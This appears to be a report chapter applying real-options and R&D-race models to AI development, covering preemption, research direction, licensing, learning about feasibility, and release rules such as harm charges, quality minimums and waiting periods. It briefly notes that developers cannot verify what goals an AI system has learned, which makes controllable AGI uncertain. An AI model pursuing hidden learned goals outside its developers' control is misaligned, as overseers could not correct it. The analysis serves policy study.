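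Competition favours the technology that is quicker to develop when customers stay with whatever arrives first, and the better technology when they will switch. Nishihara and Ohyama expect most markets to lie between these extremes. Developers have a reason to build a better AI model if companies can easily replace the one they use, and to release early if companies design their procedures around a particular model. If the first developer of AGI gained the decisive lead that Tan assumes, no later system could displace the first, so rivals would favour whichever design they could finish soonest, even if another would be better.

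Firms can face more pressure to invest before their rivals even when they have more projects to choose from. *Preemptive Investment Game with Alternative Projects* finds that adding one firm and one project at the same time leads firms to invest earlier and makes the investment less valuable. Preemption is weaker when profits from the projects are strongly correlated.

### When a better technology may arrive

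In *Strategic technology adoption taking into account future technological improvements* (Huisman and Kort, 2004), the better technology does not exist yet and will arrive at a hazard rate λ that the firms cannot influence. Each firm can invest only once, so a firm that adopts the current technology can never switch.

Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, summarise the solution. Let D₁₀ be a firm's income per unit of demand when it uses the current technology and its rival has none. Let D₁₂ be its income when it uses the current technology and its rival has the better one, and D₂₁ its income when those positions are reversed. A leader that adopts the current technology earns D₁₀ until the better one arrives and D₁₂ afterwards. A follower that waits earns nothing at first and D₂₁ afterwards. Leaving aside the cost of investing, which is the same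 for both technologies, the two positions are worth the same when

λ = (r − μ)D₁₀/(D₂₁ − D₁₂)

If the better technology is likely to arrive sooner than this, a firm does better to follow. Similar comparisons give the hazard rate at which the follower gives up on the current technology and the rate at which both firms do.

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and the drift is zero. A firm using the current technology earns 1 if it is alone, 0.5 if its rival uses the same technology and 0.25 if its rival has the better one. A firm with the better technology earns 1.5 if its rival uses the current one and 0.75 if both have the better one.

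| Average wait for the better technology | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years | Race to adopt the current technology; the loser adopts it later |
| 12.5 to 20 years | Race to adopt the current technology; the loser waits for the better one |
| 5 to 12.5 years | Each hopes the other will adopt the current technology first |
| Less than 5 years | Both wait, then race to adopt the better technology |

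If the better technology arrives before anyone has invested, the firms always adopt it. Huisman and Kort find that uncertainty about revenue also favours the better technology, because firms that wait for higher demand give it more time to arrive.

Huisman and Kort's result applies better to a commitment that would be very expensive to repeat, such as building data centres around one type of chip, than to releasing an AI model. Taken literally, the last row implies that AI developers who expect much better models within a year or two should release nothing today. They can still release models because each release leaves them free to release another.

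### Races toward easy or lucrative projects

A firm's choice of project also affects firms working on something else. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) uses the example of a vaccine and a drug treatment for the same disease. If the vaccine comes first, it is worth 10, and the treatment then adds 3. If the treatment comes first, it is worth 6, and the vaccine then adds 5. The total value is therefore 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the treatment does.

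Suppose these values are in billions of dollars, three firms are competing, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A firm working alone would take an average of one year to develop the treatment and two years to develop the vaccine. After the first invention, all three firms work on the other one. Each inventor receives the full value of its invention to society, so any mistake in the choice of project comes from the race.

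| | Value to each firm ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All three start with the vaccine | 4.03 | 12.10 |
| One firm starts with the treatment instead | 4.06 for that firm, 3.59 for each of the others | 11.23 |
| All three start with the treatment | 3.45 | 10.34 |

The best plan is for all three firms to start with the vaccine. But a firm that switches to the treatment gains $30 million and costs the other two a total of about $890 million. The switching firm is more likely to make the first discovery, and discovering a treatment reduces what a vaccine will be worth to whoever invents it. The other firms have the same incentive to switch, so in equilibrium all three start with the treatment, and each ends up about $580 million worse off than if they had all started with the vaccine.

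With only two firms, both starting with the vaccine would be an equilibrium. The third firm reduces each firm's chance of winning the second prize, which makes winning the first more important. Higher rewards can therefore worsen firms' choice of project by attracting more firms, even if they raise the value of both projects in the same proportion. This is a reason to expect the problem in a field with prizes as large as people anticipate from AGI.

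Bryan and colleagues used the projects that drug companies chose in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic to estimate the size of the distortion. They calculated that 74 per cent more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had allocated research to maximise its value to society. Most of that gap arose because companies could not capture the full social value of a vaccine. Racing explains the 10.2 per cent of the gap that would have remained even if they could.

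Researchers can also rush toward the most valuable problem. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers choosing among many problems, and finds that too many of them crowd into "hot" lines of research. One example has two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in a period, and two working on it have a 1/2 chance between them. The best plan is to start with one researcher on each problem, which gives a total expected value of 2.55, against 2.50 if both start on the valuable one. But if one researcher starts on the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining in and only 0.90 from starting on the other problem, so both choose the valuable one.

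The loss in that example is small. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that when there are many problems of very unequal value, the best allocation could be worth about 20 per cent more than the competitive one, and the loss can be larger when researchers keep moving from one problem to the next. Each researcher treats an unsolved problem as something a rival may take. A planner would be in less of a hurry, because a valuable problem keeps its value if it is left for later.

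Firms rush toward easy projects and lucrative ones for the same reason, which is that both can offer a high expected return per unit of time. Hopenhayn and Squintani define a hot line by this return. In the pandemic example, a firm working on the treatment has a hazard rate of 1 and a prize of 6, for an expected return of 6 a year, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the vaccine. Bryan and colleagues assume that three firms working on one project are three times as fast as one, so the planner is willing to put them all on the vaccine. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead assume that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so the planner would spread them out.

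Rivals may also choose approaches to the same problem that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin studied this in a 1987 paper. Suppose two firms seek the same invention, worth 100. One approach has a 50 per cent chance of working, and if both firms use it, they succeed or fail together and split the prize. The other approach has an independent 30 per cent chance. If both firms use the likelier approach, each expects 25. If one switched, the chance that at least one firm succeeded would rise from 50 to 65 per cent, but the firm that switched would expect only 22.5 and its rival 42.5. Neither firm switches, because the benefit would go to its rival. Gans similarly finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that markets concentrate too much research on the leading path.

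Stronger patents do not solve these problems. In Bryan and colleagues' model, they raise the reward for every invention and so attract more firms to the race. Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue in *The direction of innovation* that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that firms could have made but did not. For example, a government would need to know that a vaccine was possible to reward firms for choosing it over a treatment. Llambias and Murphy (2026) propose in *Research Races* high patent fees, which make small inventions less worthwhile and encourage firms to continue until they have a large one. Bryan and colleagues suggest promising in advance to buy the more valuable product, subsidising work on it, or letting competitors do research together.

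### Selling, licensing, sharing or keeping a technology in-house

A firm that develops a technology must also choose how to profit from it. Smit and Trigeorgis, in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, treat research as buying an option. Once the research succeeds, the firm can pay again to bring the product to market, or decide not to launch it. A licence gives another company the same kind of option.

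Whether the owner should sell a licence depends on the size of the bonus it earns from being alone in the market. In the example based on Dahl and Stokkereit's model, suppose the leader's technology has succeeded, demand is 2 and nobody can copy the technology without permission. Without a licence, the follower would wait until demand reaches 4 and then develop the other technology, a plan worth $0.75 billion today. Using the leader's technology would be worth $3 billion before any fee, so the follower would pay up to $2.25 billion for a licence. But selling would end the leader's bonus sooner. That would cost the leader $2 billion if the bonus equals its ordinary income, so it should sell, but $3 billion if the bonus is one and a half times as large, in which case it should refuse. If the bonus were large enough to start a race in this example, selling would cost the leader about $7 billion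 or more, so firms that race hard to be first will probably not want to license what they win.

Firms that develop a technology jointly do not race each other. Smit and Trigeorgis, in *R&D Option Strategies*, argue that partners share the cost of research and can wait for the right moment to invest, although each gives up the chance to shut the other out. In Weeds's example with 20 per cent volatility, two partners sharing a lone firm's option would each have nearly $140 million, compared with $11 million for each rival at the start of the race.

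To achieve this, the firms need a contract that a court will enforce. Huisman and colleagues consider an agreement in which one firm invests first and pays the other to hold back. If the agreement were only an informal promise, the leader would have no reason to pay once it had invested, so the other firm would not hold back. Competition law may forbid an enforceable contract, so Bryan and colleagues propose exemptions for joint research.

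Consumer electronics companies have both fought over standards and agreed on them. JVC, Sony and Philips introduced incompatible video recorders, and Smit and Trigeorgis describe the losers as badly damaged. *Co-Opetition and Prelaunch in Standard Setting for Developing Technologies* points out that the industry later agreed on a common standard for the compact disc, even though its sponsors then had to share the profits. A joint venture can also be an option to expand. Smit and Trigeorgis cite a study by Kogut in which partners were more likely to buy out a venture when its market grew faster than expected, but no more likely to dissolve it when sales were disappointing. A company would behave the same way if it held an option that cost little to keep.

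A firm can also keep a technology in-house and use it to develop the next one. Most option games leave this choice out, because in them a technology earns money only when the firm brings it to market. A small extension of Loury's race shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that two AI developers are racing for a future prize V, each with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and that the loser gets nothing. One of them already has a useful model. If it releases the model, it earns s a year until the race ends, but its rival learns from the release and speeds up to a hazard rate of 0.25. With interest at 4 per cent,

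value of keeping the model in-house = 0.2V/0.44

value of releasing it = (0.2V + s)/0.49

The developer should release the model only if s is more than about 2.3 per cent of V. Sales would have to bring in more than about $2.3 billion a year after costs if the prize were $100 billion, and $23 billion if it were $1 trillion. A developer that expects a larger prize from the next system therefore has more reason to withhold its current model.

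Sales can also pay for research. If income from the released model let the developer raise its own hazard rate to 0.22, the figure would fall to about 1.2 per cent of V. If customers used computing capacity that its researchers needed, the figure would rise. A fuller analysis would include the option to release later, which loses value if a rival releases something as good in the meantime. It would also need separate payoffs for harm that customers could do with a released model and harm that the model could do inside the company, since keeping the model in-house prevents only the harm by customers.

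## Whether the technology will work: technical feasibility

The firms in the last two sections knew their odds. Weitzman's firm knew that omega had a 20 per cent chance of saving money, and Bryan and colleagues' drug companies knew how long a vaccine would take on average. Investment models can also describe a developer that does not know whether its technology will work, and their advice depends on how they represent that uncertainty. A known chance of failure mostly makes a project less valuable, while doubts that only research can settle are a reason to start early, invest in stages and give up after enough failures.

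### When the odds are known

Suppose research costs 100 and has a one-in-four chance of producing a product. In the lone investor's example with 20 per cent volatility, a firm sure of success would wait to invest until the product was worth 200. With a one-in-four chance, it would wait until a working product would be worth 800, because the risk of failure cuts the expected payoff to a quarter and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

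Weeds's constant hazard rate has a similar effect, though it also adds a delay. A firm in that model will always succeed eventually if it continues its research and no rival succeeds first. The model therefore allows for slow research, but not for the possibility that the technology is infeasible.

A known chance of technical failure matters a little more when firms compete. Smit and Trigeorgis find that it lowers the value of investing early to keep a rival out, because the research may not produce the cost advantage needed to deter the rival.

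### Costs that only spending can reveal

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) distinguishes two reasons why a firm may not know what a project will cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the project will need, which the firm learns only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the firm is working. An AI developer faces both if it knows neither how much computing power a system will need nor what chips will cost next year.

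Technical uncertainty favours starting a project. In one of Pindyck's examples, a finished project is worth $2.8. The first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of completing the project; otherwise the firm needs a second phase costing $4. Starting is worth 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = $0.40, because the firm can stop if it needs the second phase. If it had to finish, its expected cost would be $3, more than the finished project is worth.

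Input cost uncertainty favours waiting. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Ignoring interest, investing now gains $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls to $2 has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60.

Pindyck also solves a model in which both kinds of uncertainty last throughout the project. The table gives the highest expected cost at which a firm should start a project worth 10, if it can spend up to 2 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

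| | Input prices steady | Input costs vary by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No technical uncertainty | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Technical uncertainty as large as the expected cost | 13.8 | 7.6 |

When prices are steady, high technical uncertainty makes it worth starting a project that the firm expects to cost more than it will earn. Fairly ordinary movements in input costs can reverse this. Pindyck expects technical uncertainty to outweigh these movements only in projects such as research programmes, where it can be even larger than in the table.

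### Paying in stages

The right to stop is worth most when a cheap early stage can reveal that an expensive later one would be pointless. Suppose a developer must run an experiment, build a full-size system and then launch it. The finished product would be worth $30 billion. Ignoring interest, the developer can value the programme by working backwards from the launch (amounts in billions of dollars).

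| Stage | Cost | Chance of success | Value on reaching this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5 | 100% | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Full-size system | 4 | 50% | 0.5 × 25 − 4 = 8.5 |
| Experiment | 1 | 30% | 0.3 × 8.5 − 1 = 1.55 |

If the developer had to commit the whole $10 billion at the start, its expected revenue would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 30 = $4.5 billion, for an expected net loss of $5.5 billion. If it can stop after a failure, the programme is worth $1.55 billion, because the developer pays the full amount only 15 per cent of the time.

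The order of the stages matters too. If the developer had to build the full-size system before running the experiment, the programme would be worth minus $0.75 billion and the developer should not start it.

### When success may be impossible

Each stage in that example has a clear result, but research often keeps failing, and the developer cannot tell whether it has been unlucky or is attempting the impossible.

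Suppose that the technology is either feasible, in which case a laboratory succeeds at a hazard rate λ, or infeasible, in which case it never will. Let p₀ be the developer's initial belief that the technology is feasible. The chance that it is feasible but the laboratory has still not succeeded by time t is p₀e^(−λt). The chance that it is infeasible is 1 − p₀, and then failure is certain. By Bayes' rule, the belief after t years without success is

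p = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

Suppose the prize is 100, the hazard rate λ is 0.2 a year and research costs 5 a year. If the technology is feasible with probability p, research brings in an expected p × 0.2 × 100 = 20p a year. The laboratory should therefore quit once p falls below 0.25, since further failures would only lower p. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna 2019) uses the same threshold, which is the yearly cost divided by the product of the hazard rate and the prize.

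A developer that starts with a belief of 0.5 reaches 0.25 after ln 3/0.2, or about 5.5 years. It has a one-in-six chance of abandoning a technology that would have worked.

A known average hazard rate is not an adequate substitute for doubt about whether the technology is possible. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or zero, its average is 0.1. A developer certain that the rate was 0.1 would never quit, and its programme would be worth 50, ignoring interest. The programme that may be impossible is worth only 11.3, even with the option to stop.

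### Learning from a rival's failures

If two firms try the same approach and see each other fail, evidence builds up twice as fast, so both quit after about 2.7 years, having done the same 5.5 years of research between them. If their approaches succeed or fail independently, neither firm learns anything from the other's failure, and each continues for the full 5.5 years.

Rivalry does not harm the two identical firms in this example, because they stop exactly when a single owner would stop them. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) reaches a similar result for firms choosing between an established method and a new one that may not work. But if one firm is better at using the new method, the weaker firm keeps using it longer than is best for the pair. When patents are strong, the weaker firm gains from this because its failures also discourage the stronger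 firm.

Rivals' results may take years to arrive. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) gives the example of the search for planets outside the solar system. A student choosing a topic in the early 1980s had more reason to be hopeful than one in 1992, but also had to worry that another team was about to succeed. Didier Queloz started his doctorate in 1992, and he and Michel Mayor announced the discovery of such a planet in 1995.

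The example above can show why the more pessimistic student might be the one to join. Suppose results take two years to arrive and two other laboratories have each been working for the past two years. A newcomer that puts feasibility at 50 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance that the technology works and neither laboratory has already found it, so it should stay out. If both laboratories stop and all their results are failures, the newcomer's belief falls to 31 per cent, but it should start because nobody is ahead of it any more. Klein and colleagues find that long delays can make investment stop and start again in this way. Without delays, investment continues until belief reaches the threshold and then stops for good.

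### Letting someone else do the experiment

In those races, a firm that held back risked losing the prize. But if others could still profit after a rival succeeded, a firm may do better to let the rival pay for the research. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) showed that when firms can see each other's results, information becomes a public good and each firm is tempted to free-ride.

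*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a simpler version in which one success proves that a method works for everybody, as when health authorities test a new drug. Suppose each of two laboratories can earn a safe 1 a year or try a new method, which pays 10 about once every five years if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At 4 per cent interest, the paper's formula implies that two cooperating laboratories should continue until they believe the chance that the method works has fallen to 8 per cent. In the symmetric equilibrium, laboratories acting separately stop at 14 per cent, as a lone laboratory would. Starting from even odds, if neither succeeds, the separate laboratories do about nine laboratory-years of research instead of twelve, and they do it more slowly.

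Bolton and Harris also found that a firm may experiment more today if good results would persuade others to experiment tomorrow, which counteracts free-riding. This does not happen in Keller and colleagues' model, because there is nothing left to learn after the first success. Free-riding also depends on the assumption that firms respond only to the current belief. Hörner et al. (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, show that if payoffs also fluctuate continuously, firms whose plans can depend on past behaviour can reach the efficient outcome.

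Whether AI developers race or free-ride on one another's research therefore depends on what they could still gain after a rival succeeds. The same firm could do both, racing for a decisive lead while letting others test an idea it could easily copy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are similarly tempted to wait when a rival's release would show whether a technology is safe.

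Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, study a two-stage race towards a product that may not be viable. They find that firms may stop research too early when the product is valuable.

### When failures stay secret

Firms often know when a rival succeeds but not when it fails. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that each watch for private evidence that a shared project is bad. If the project is good, the first firm to invest gets the entire payoff. But the first to invest faces a winner's curse. If nobody else has invested yet, the project is more likely to be bad, because rivals may have discovered a flaw and dropped out.

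In one example, the project has an even chance of being good, investing costs 0.7 and success pays 1. If the project is bad, each firm discovers this at a hazard rate of 0.8 a year (taking the unit of time as a year). If failures are public, the firms are confident enough to invest after 0.53 years without one. If failures are secret, they wait at least 1.06 years.

Openness lets the firms learn faster, but competition makes them invest sooner, until their expected profit is zero, just as it is without openness. In both cases, 43 per cent of bad projects receive investment. The result depends on the firms being identical and the loser getting nothing. If the second firm also earns something from a good project, some disclosure can be valuable, especially when one firm discloses more than the other.

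Firms seem to learn from one another's exits. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a study by Krieger, who found that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival abandoned one that used similar technology, even though the rival's exit reduced competition.

A firm with better evidence can lose from this kind of learning. In Awaya and Krishna's model, an established firm knows more than a startup about whether an innovation is feasible. If the established firm's evidence is bad, it leaves early, because waiting to learn the startup's weaker evidence is not worthwhile. The startup sees it leave and learns that its evidence was bad. If the startup's own evidence is good, it may carry on alone and win. The model has an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more on average than the established firm, and this is the only equilibrium when the established firm is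 much better informed. If firms could not see each other quit, the established firm would do better than the startup.

### Learning from a rival's success

Others can learn that something works even when the method stays secret. In September 2026, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics, after hearing that others had solved two of them and after its new internal model had done unusually well on benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents first solved a related but easier problem about fluids. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. They had a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

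OpenAI later learned that the rumour was partly wrong, because the researchers behind it had solved a version of the easier problem, not Navier–Stokes. But even an unreliable rumour can justify starting. In the example with a threshold of 0.25, a firm that puts feasibility at 20 per cent should stay out. If the rumour is twice as likely to circulate when the technology is feasible as when it is not, hearing it should raise the firm's belief to 33 per cent, which is enough to justify two years of research if nobody has taken the prize.

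A safety warning can have a similar effect. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. The proof helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and that the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced. Advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they stay silent more often. Unless the reward for reporting is large, exactly half of the warnings then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others. How much a firm should infer from an announcement therefore depends on which kinds of firm would have stayed silent.

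### Where the starting belief comes from

All these calculations require a prior, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability assigned to each before the research begins. A drug company can base its prior on how often similar drugs have failed, but nobody has a comparable record for a technology that has never existed.

The list of possibilities a developer considers can matter as much as the probabilities it assigns to them. In the example with a prize of 100, the developer assumed that a feasible technology would arrive at a hazard rate of 0.2. Suppose it still gives feasibility a 50 per cent chance, but splits this equally between hazard rates of 0.2 and 0.05. It should now quit after about two years instead of 5.5, even though it starts with the same probability that the technology is impossible.

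If the developer can give only a range for its prior, the advice may change completely within that range.

| Initial belief that the technology is feasible | Years of failure before quitting | Value of the programme, ignoring interest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Do not start | 0 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| 80% | 12.4 | 42.6 |

A developer whose range runs from 30 to 80 per cent should start, and can decide later when to stop. If the range runs from 20 to 80 per cent, the model does not determine the choice without a further rule. For example, the developer would stay out if it always assumed the worst case, but would start if it used the middle of the range.

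Staged investment is less sensitive to the prior probability of success. In the example with a $1 billion experiment, the developer should pay for the experiment if its chance of success is above 12 per cent, but commit to the whole programme in advance only if the chance is above 67 per cent. A developer whose range of estimates lies between those figures can run the experiment without settling on a single estimate.

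Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, note that people who value staged technology investments usually take the probabilities from market volatility or informal expert judgement. The paper proposes deriving each probability from experts' structured comparisons and stating it separately. This would show where two analysts disagree, but not which of them was right.

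People with different priors continue to disagree as failures accumulate, because each year of one laboratory's failure multiplies everyone's odds that the technology is feasible by the same 0.82. The most optimistic firm in a race therefore determines how long the research continues. For example, if firms with priors of 30 and 80 per cent race each other and neither changes its mind because of the other's opinion, the pessimist leaves within eight months and the optimist continues for almost twelve years.

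Success is better evidence, but people must still agree on what it is evidence of. OpenAI's proof shows that AI can solve a problem that had been open for about 90 years, but not whether the same methods can lead to AGI, or at what cost. Suppose someone gives the methods an even chance of leading to AGI, and is certain that, if they can, such a proof would have appeared by now. Seeing the proof should raise that person's belief to 67 per cent if they think it had a 50 per cent chance of appearing even if the methods cannot lead to AGI, but only to 53 per cent if they put that chance at 90 per cent.

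The belief formula also assumes that everyone can recognise a success. OpenAI could check its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but there is no agreed test for AGI. Building AGI also would not show that anyone could control it. Choi and colleagues point out that developers using current training methods have no sure way to verify what goals a system has learned. A developer could therefore be nearly certain that AGI is feasible but have little idea whether controllable AGI is feasible.

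## Whether it may be released: ethical feasibility

A developer whose technology works must still decide whether releasing it would be acceptable. Investment models can include an ethical limit if someone first states it as a payoff, a list of permitted choices, a probability or a date. Modelers can then calculate how firms would respond to the limit, but not whether it is right.

| How the limit enters | What changes | What one must assume |
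|---|---|---|
| Harm as a cost | The firm expects to pay a tax or damages | Somebody can put a figure on the harm, and the firm can pay it |
| Prohibition | The firm loses some of its options, or may not release until it meets a standard | Somebody can define what is forbidden and check for it |
| Public rejection | Profits may collapse after launch | The public notices the harm and acts on it |
| Society's reason to wait | A planner decides, and counts everyone's gains and losses | Waiting brings information, and people agree on how to measure welfare |

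### Why a price and a prohibition differ

Suppose a project costs $100 billion and β is 2, so a lone firm would invest once the project was worth $200 billion. If the firm also expects to pay $50 billion for the harm it does, its total cost is $150 billion and its trigger rises to $300 billion. The charge delays the release, and may prevent it if the project never becomes that valuable. Unlike a prohibition, though, the charge still lets the firm go ahead if the project becomes valuable enough.

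The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If respecting other people's rights is a goal, violating them counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the violation. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which rule out certain actions whatever the benefit. For an ordinary product, a high charge and a ban may lead to the same decision. They are less likely to do so for a technology whose owner expects to earn trillions of dollars, because the owner could afford almost any charge.

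A side constraint cannot be modelled as an infinite price on harm. Almost any release has some tiny chance of killing someone, so its expected cost would be infinite and the firm could never release anything. A workable prohibition therefore needs a threshold, such as "no release while the chance of serious harm is above 1 per cent". Nozick also left open whether side constraints still hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. If they do not, they are closer to a very high price.

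Setting the price is difficult too. Choi and colleagues show that making a monopolist pay for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious, because it does not receive all the benefits. Suppose a release would earn the firm $20 billion, give consumers $60 billion more in value than they pay, and cause an expected $60 billion of harm. Society would gain $20 billion, but a firm liable for all the harm would lose $40 billion and would not release. The firm's incentives match society's if the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the benefits, which here is a quarter. It would then expect to pay $15 billion and would release.

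A firm also cannot pay more than it has. If it owns $50 billion and a disaster would cost $500 billion, the threat of a lawsuit covers at most a tenth of the damage. (Liability for a disaster that ruins every competitor raises further problems.)

### When the public might say no

Public rejection reduces the return on a technology as a tax would, although no authority sets it. Gries and Naudé contrast their economic approach with a literature dominated by "technical and ethical feasibility", but ethics enters their model indirectly, because consumers may turn against AGI and governments may restrict or nationalise it.

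The risk of a backlash can delay or hasten release, depending on whether it threatens existing products or only new ones. At 4 per cent interest, the lone firm's trigger of $200 billion corresponds to profits of $8 billion a year. If there is a 4 per cent chance each year that public anger will end those profits permanently, each dollar of annual profit is worth half as much, and the firm waits until it could earn $16 billion a year. If there is instead an 8 per cent chance each year of a law that bans new products but spares existing ones, the firm releases sooner, when it could earn $6 billion a year, so that its product is on the market before the ban.

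Fear of rejection is also an unreliable substitute for moral judgement. A firm can ignore harm that its customers do not notice or that falls on people who are not its customers. The public may also reject something harmless.

### A race to release

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that are already developing AI and must each choose a release date. After t years of development, a model has quality

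q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market and the other gets 1 − α. A firm's payoff is its share multiplied by the quality of its model, discounted from the release date. Each release also does harm of (1 − q)², so a crude model is much more dangerous than a polished one.

Suppose that γ is 0.5, the interest rate is 5 per cent, α is 0.7 and the market for a perfect model is worth $100 billion. A monopolist would release when quality was no longer growing faster than the interest rate, which is after

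(1/γ) × ln((γ + r)/r) = 4.8 years

with a quality of 0.91. A firm whose rival has already released would choose the same date, since nobody can preempt it any more, and its position is worth $21.5 billion today. Leading becomes worth that much after only 0.77 years, when quality is 0.32. By the logic of rent equalisation, that is when the first release happens.

The two firms cannot both release at that date in equilibrium, although Qi states that they do. They would split the market and get $15.3 billion each, so either could do better by waiting until 4.8 years and getting $21.5 billion. In equilibrium, one firm releases at 0.77 years and the other about four years later. With these numbers, the model predicts a long gap between releases, which does not match the cluster of frontier models released in November 2025 that Qi cites as confirmation.

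The table compares several rules. It gives each position's value today, in billions of dollars, after any charge. The charge is $100 billion × (1 − q)² times the firm's market share.

| Rule | First release: year (quality) | Second release: year (quality) | Value of leading, following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 (0.32) | 4.80 (0.91) | 21.5, 21.5 |
| Charge for harm | 1.55 (0.54) | 5.08 (0.92) | 21.3, 21.3 |
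| Minimum quality of 0.8 for both | 3.22 (0.80) | 3.22 (0.80) | 34.1 each |
| Minimum quality of 0.8 for one | 3.22 (0.80) | 4.80 (0.91) | 47.7, 21.5 |
| One-year wait after submission | 1.77 (0.32) | 5.80 (0.91) | 20.4, 20.4 |

The charge doubles the time to the first release. But if the market were worth $1 trillion, the same charge would put the first release at 0.90 years, almost as early as with no charge. A minimum quality of 0.8 would still delay it to 3.2 years.

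When the minimum applies to both firms, they release together as soon as they meet it, because sharing the market at that point is worth more than following later. The rule raises the value of each firm's position by nearly 60 per cent. The second release comes sooner and at lower quality than it would without the rule, but the total discounted harm from both releases falls by about 85 per cent. Qi's planner, who gives harm the same weight as the value of the market, would set a higher minimum, at about 0.93.

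### If only one firm holds back

When the minimum binds only one firm, its rival could release at any time but has no reason to hurry, because the constrained firm cannot release before 3.2 years. The rival's model is still improving much faster than 5 per cent a year, so the rival waits until just before that date. One firm's restraint thus makes the other wait more than four times as long as it otherwise would. The constrained firm releases second, after 4.8 years, but loses nothing, because its position is still worth $21.5 billion, the same as in the unrestricted race.

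This depends on several assumptions:

- The restraint must be binding. Once the rival is waiting, the constrained firm could more than double its payoff by breaking its promise and releasing at 3.1 years. A rival that expected this would not wait.
- The firms must be equally fast. A firm that developed twice as fast as its rival would lead an unrestricted race, with a position worth $36.1 billion. The same minimum would cost it the lead and leave it with $24.5 billion.
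- The firm must keep developing while it holds back. If it instead stopped all work for its first two years, its position would be worth $19.4 billion. The rival would still wait, but only until about 2.8 years.
- There must be only one rival. With three firms, and the two followers sharing 30 per cent of the market, the first release comes after 0.34 years. If one firm holds back, the other two still race each other to that date, so its restraint achieves nothing, although it also costs nothing.

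Qi also assumes that the leader gets 70 per cent of the market whether it is ahead by a day or by four years, and keeps that share when a much better model appears. If customers switched to better models, releasing a crude model first would be worth less, and firms would wait longer even without a rule.

### Do mandatory delays backfire?

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes AI less safe. Suppose firms must submit a finished model for review, cannot change it during the review, and may release it one year after submitting it. Qi argues that they would submit a year earlier to keep the same release date, and so would release worse models.

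Qi's equations do not support this. A one-year wait multiplies the payoffs from leading and following by the same discount factor, so they are still equal when the first firm submits at 0.77 years. The submitted model has the same quality as before and reaches the public a year later. The wait postpones whatever good or harm the model will do, without making the model safer. It would do more if the review could identify and block dangerous models.

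If firms could improve their models during the waiting period, they would announce them immediately to start the wait, and the rule would in effect set an earliest release date. A one-year wait would then raise the quality of the first release from 0.32 to 0.39. Qi overstates this benefit by assuming that the whole waiting period would be added to development time.

### Society's own reason to wait

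A planner who cared about everyone could also have reason to delay, even with no race to restrain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Land left alone can still be developed later, but nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, this asymmetry gives even a risk-neutral planner a reason to wait.

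Quasi-option value is the OECD's term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how it relates to the option value in investment theory. The two values can differ. In the earlier example with two dates, two-thirds of the gain from waiting was quasi-option value, because it came from being able to refuse after bad news. The other third was interest saved by paying later, which did not depend on information.

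Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, a planner adopts it in a given sector only when the extra output today exceeds

(belief that a disaster will ever happen) × (its hazard rate if so) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (loss if it cannot)

As years pass without a disaster, the planner's belief that one is possible falls, and the planner allows the technology into more dangerous sectors. In the paper's example, the belief starts at 20 per cent, the hazard rate is 5 per cent a year and half the sectors could not switch back. The damage in a sector would be one to five times what the sector produces with the technology.

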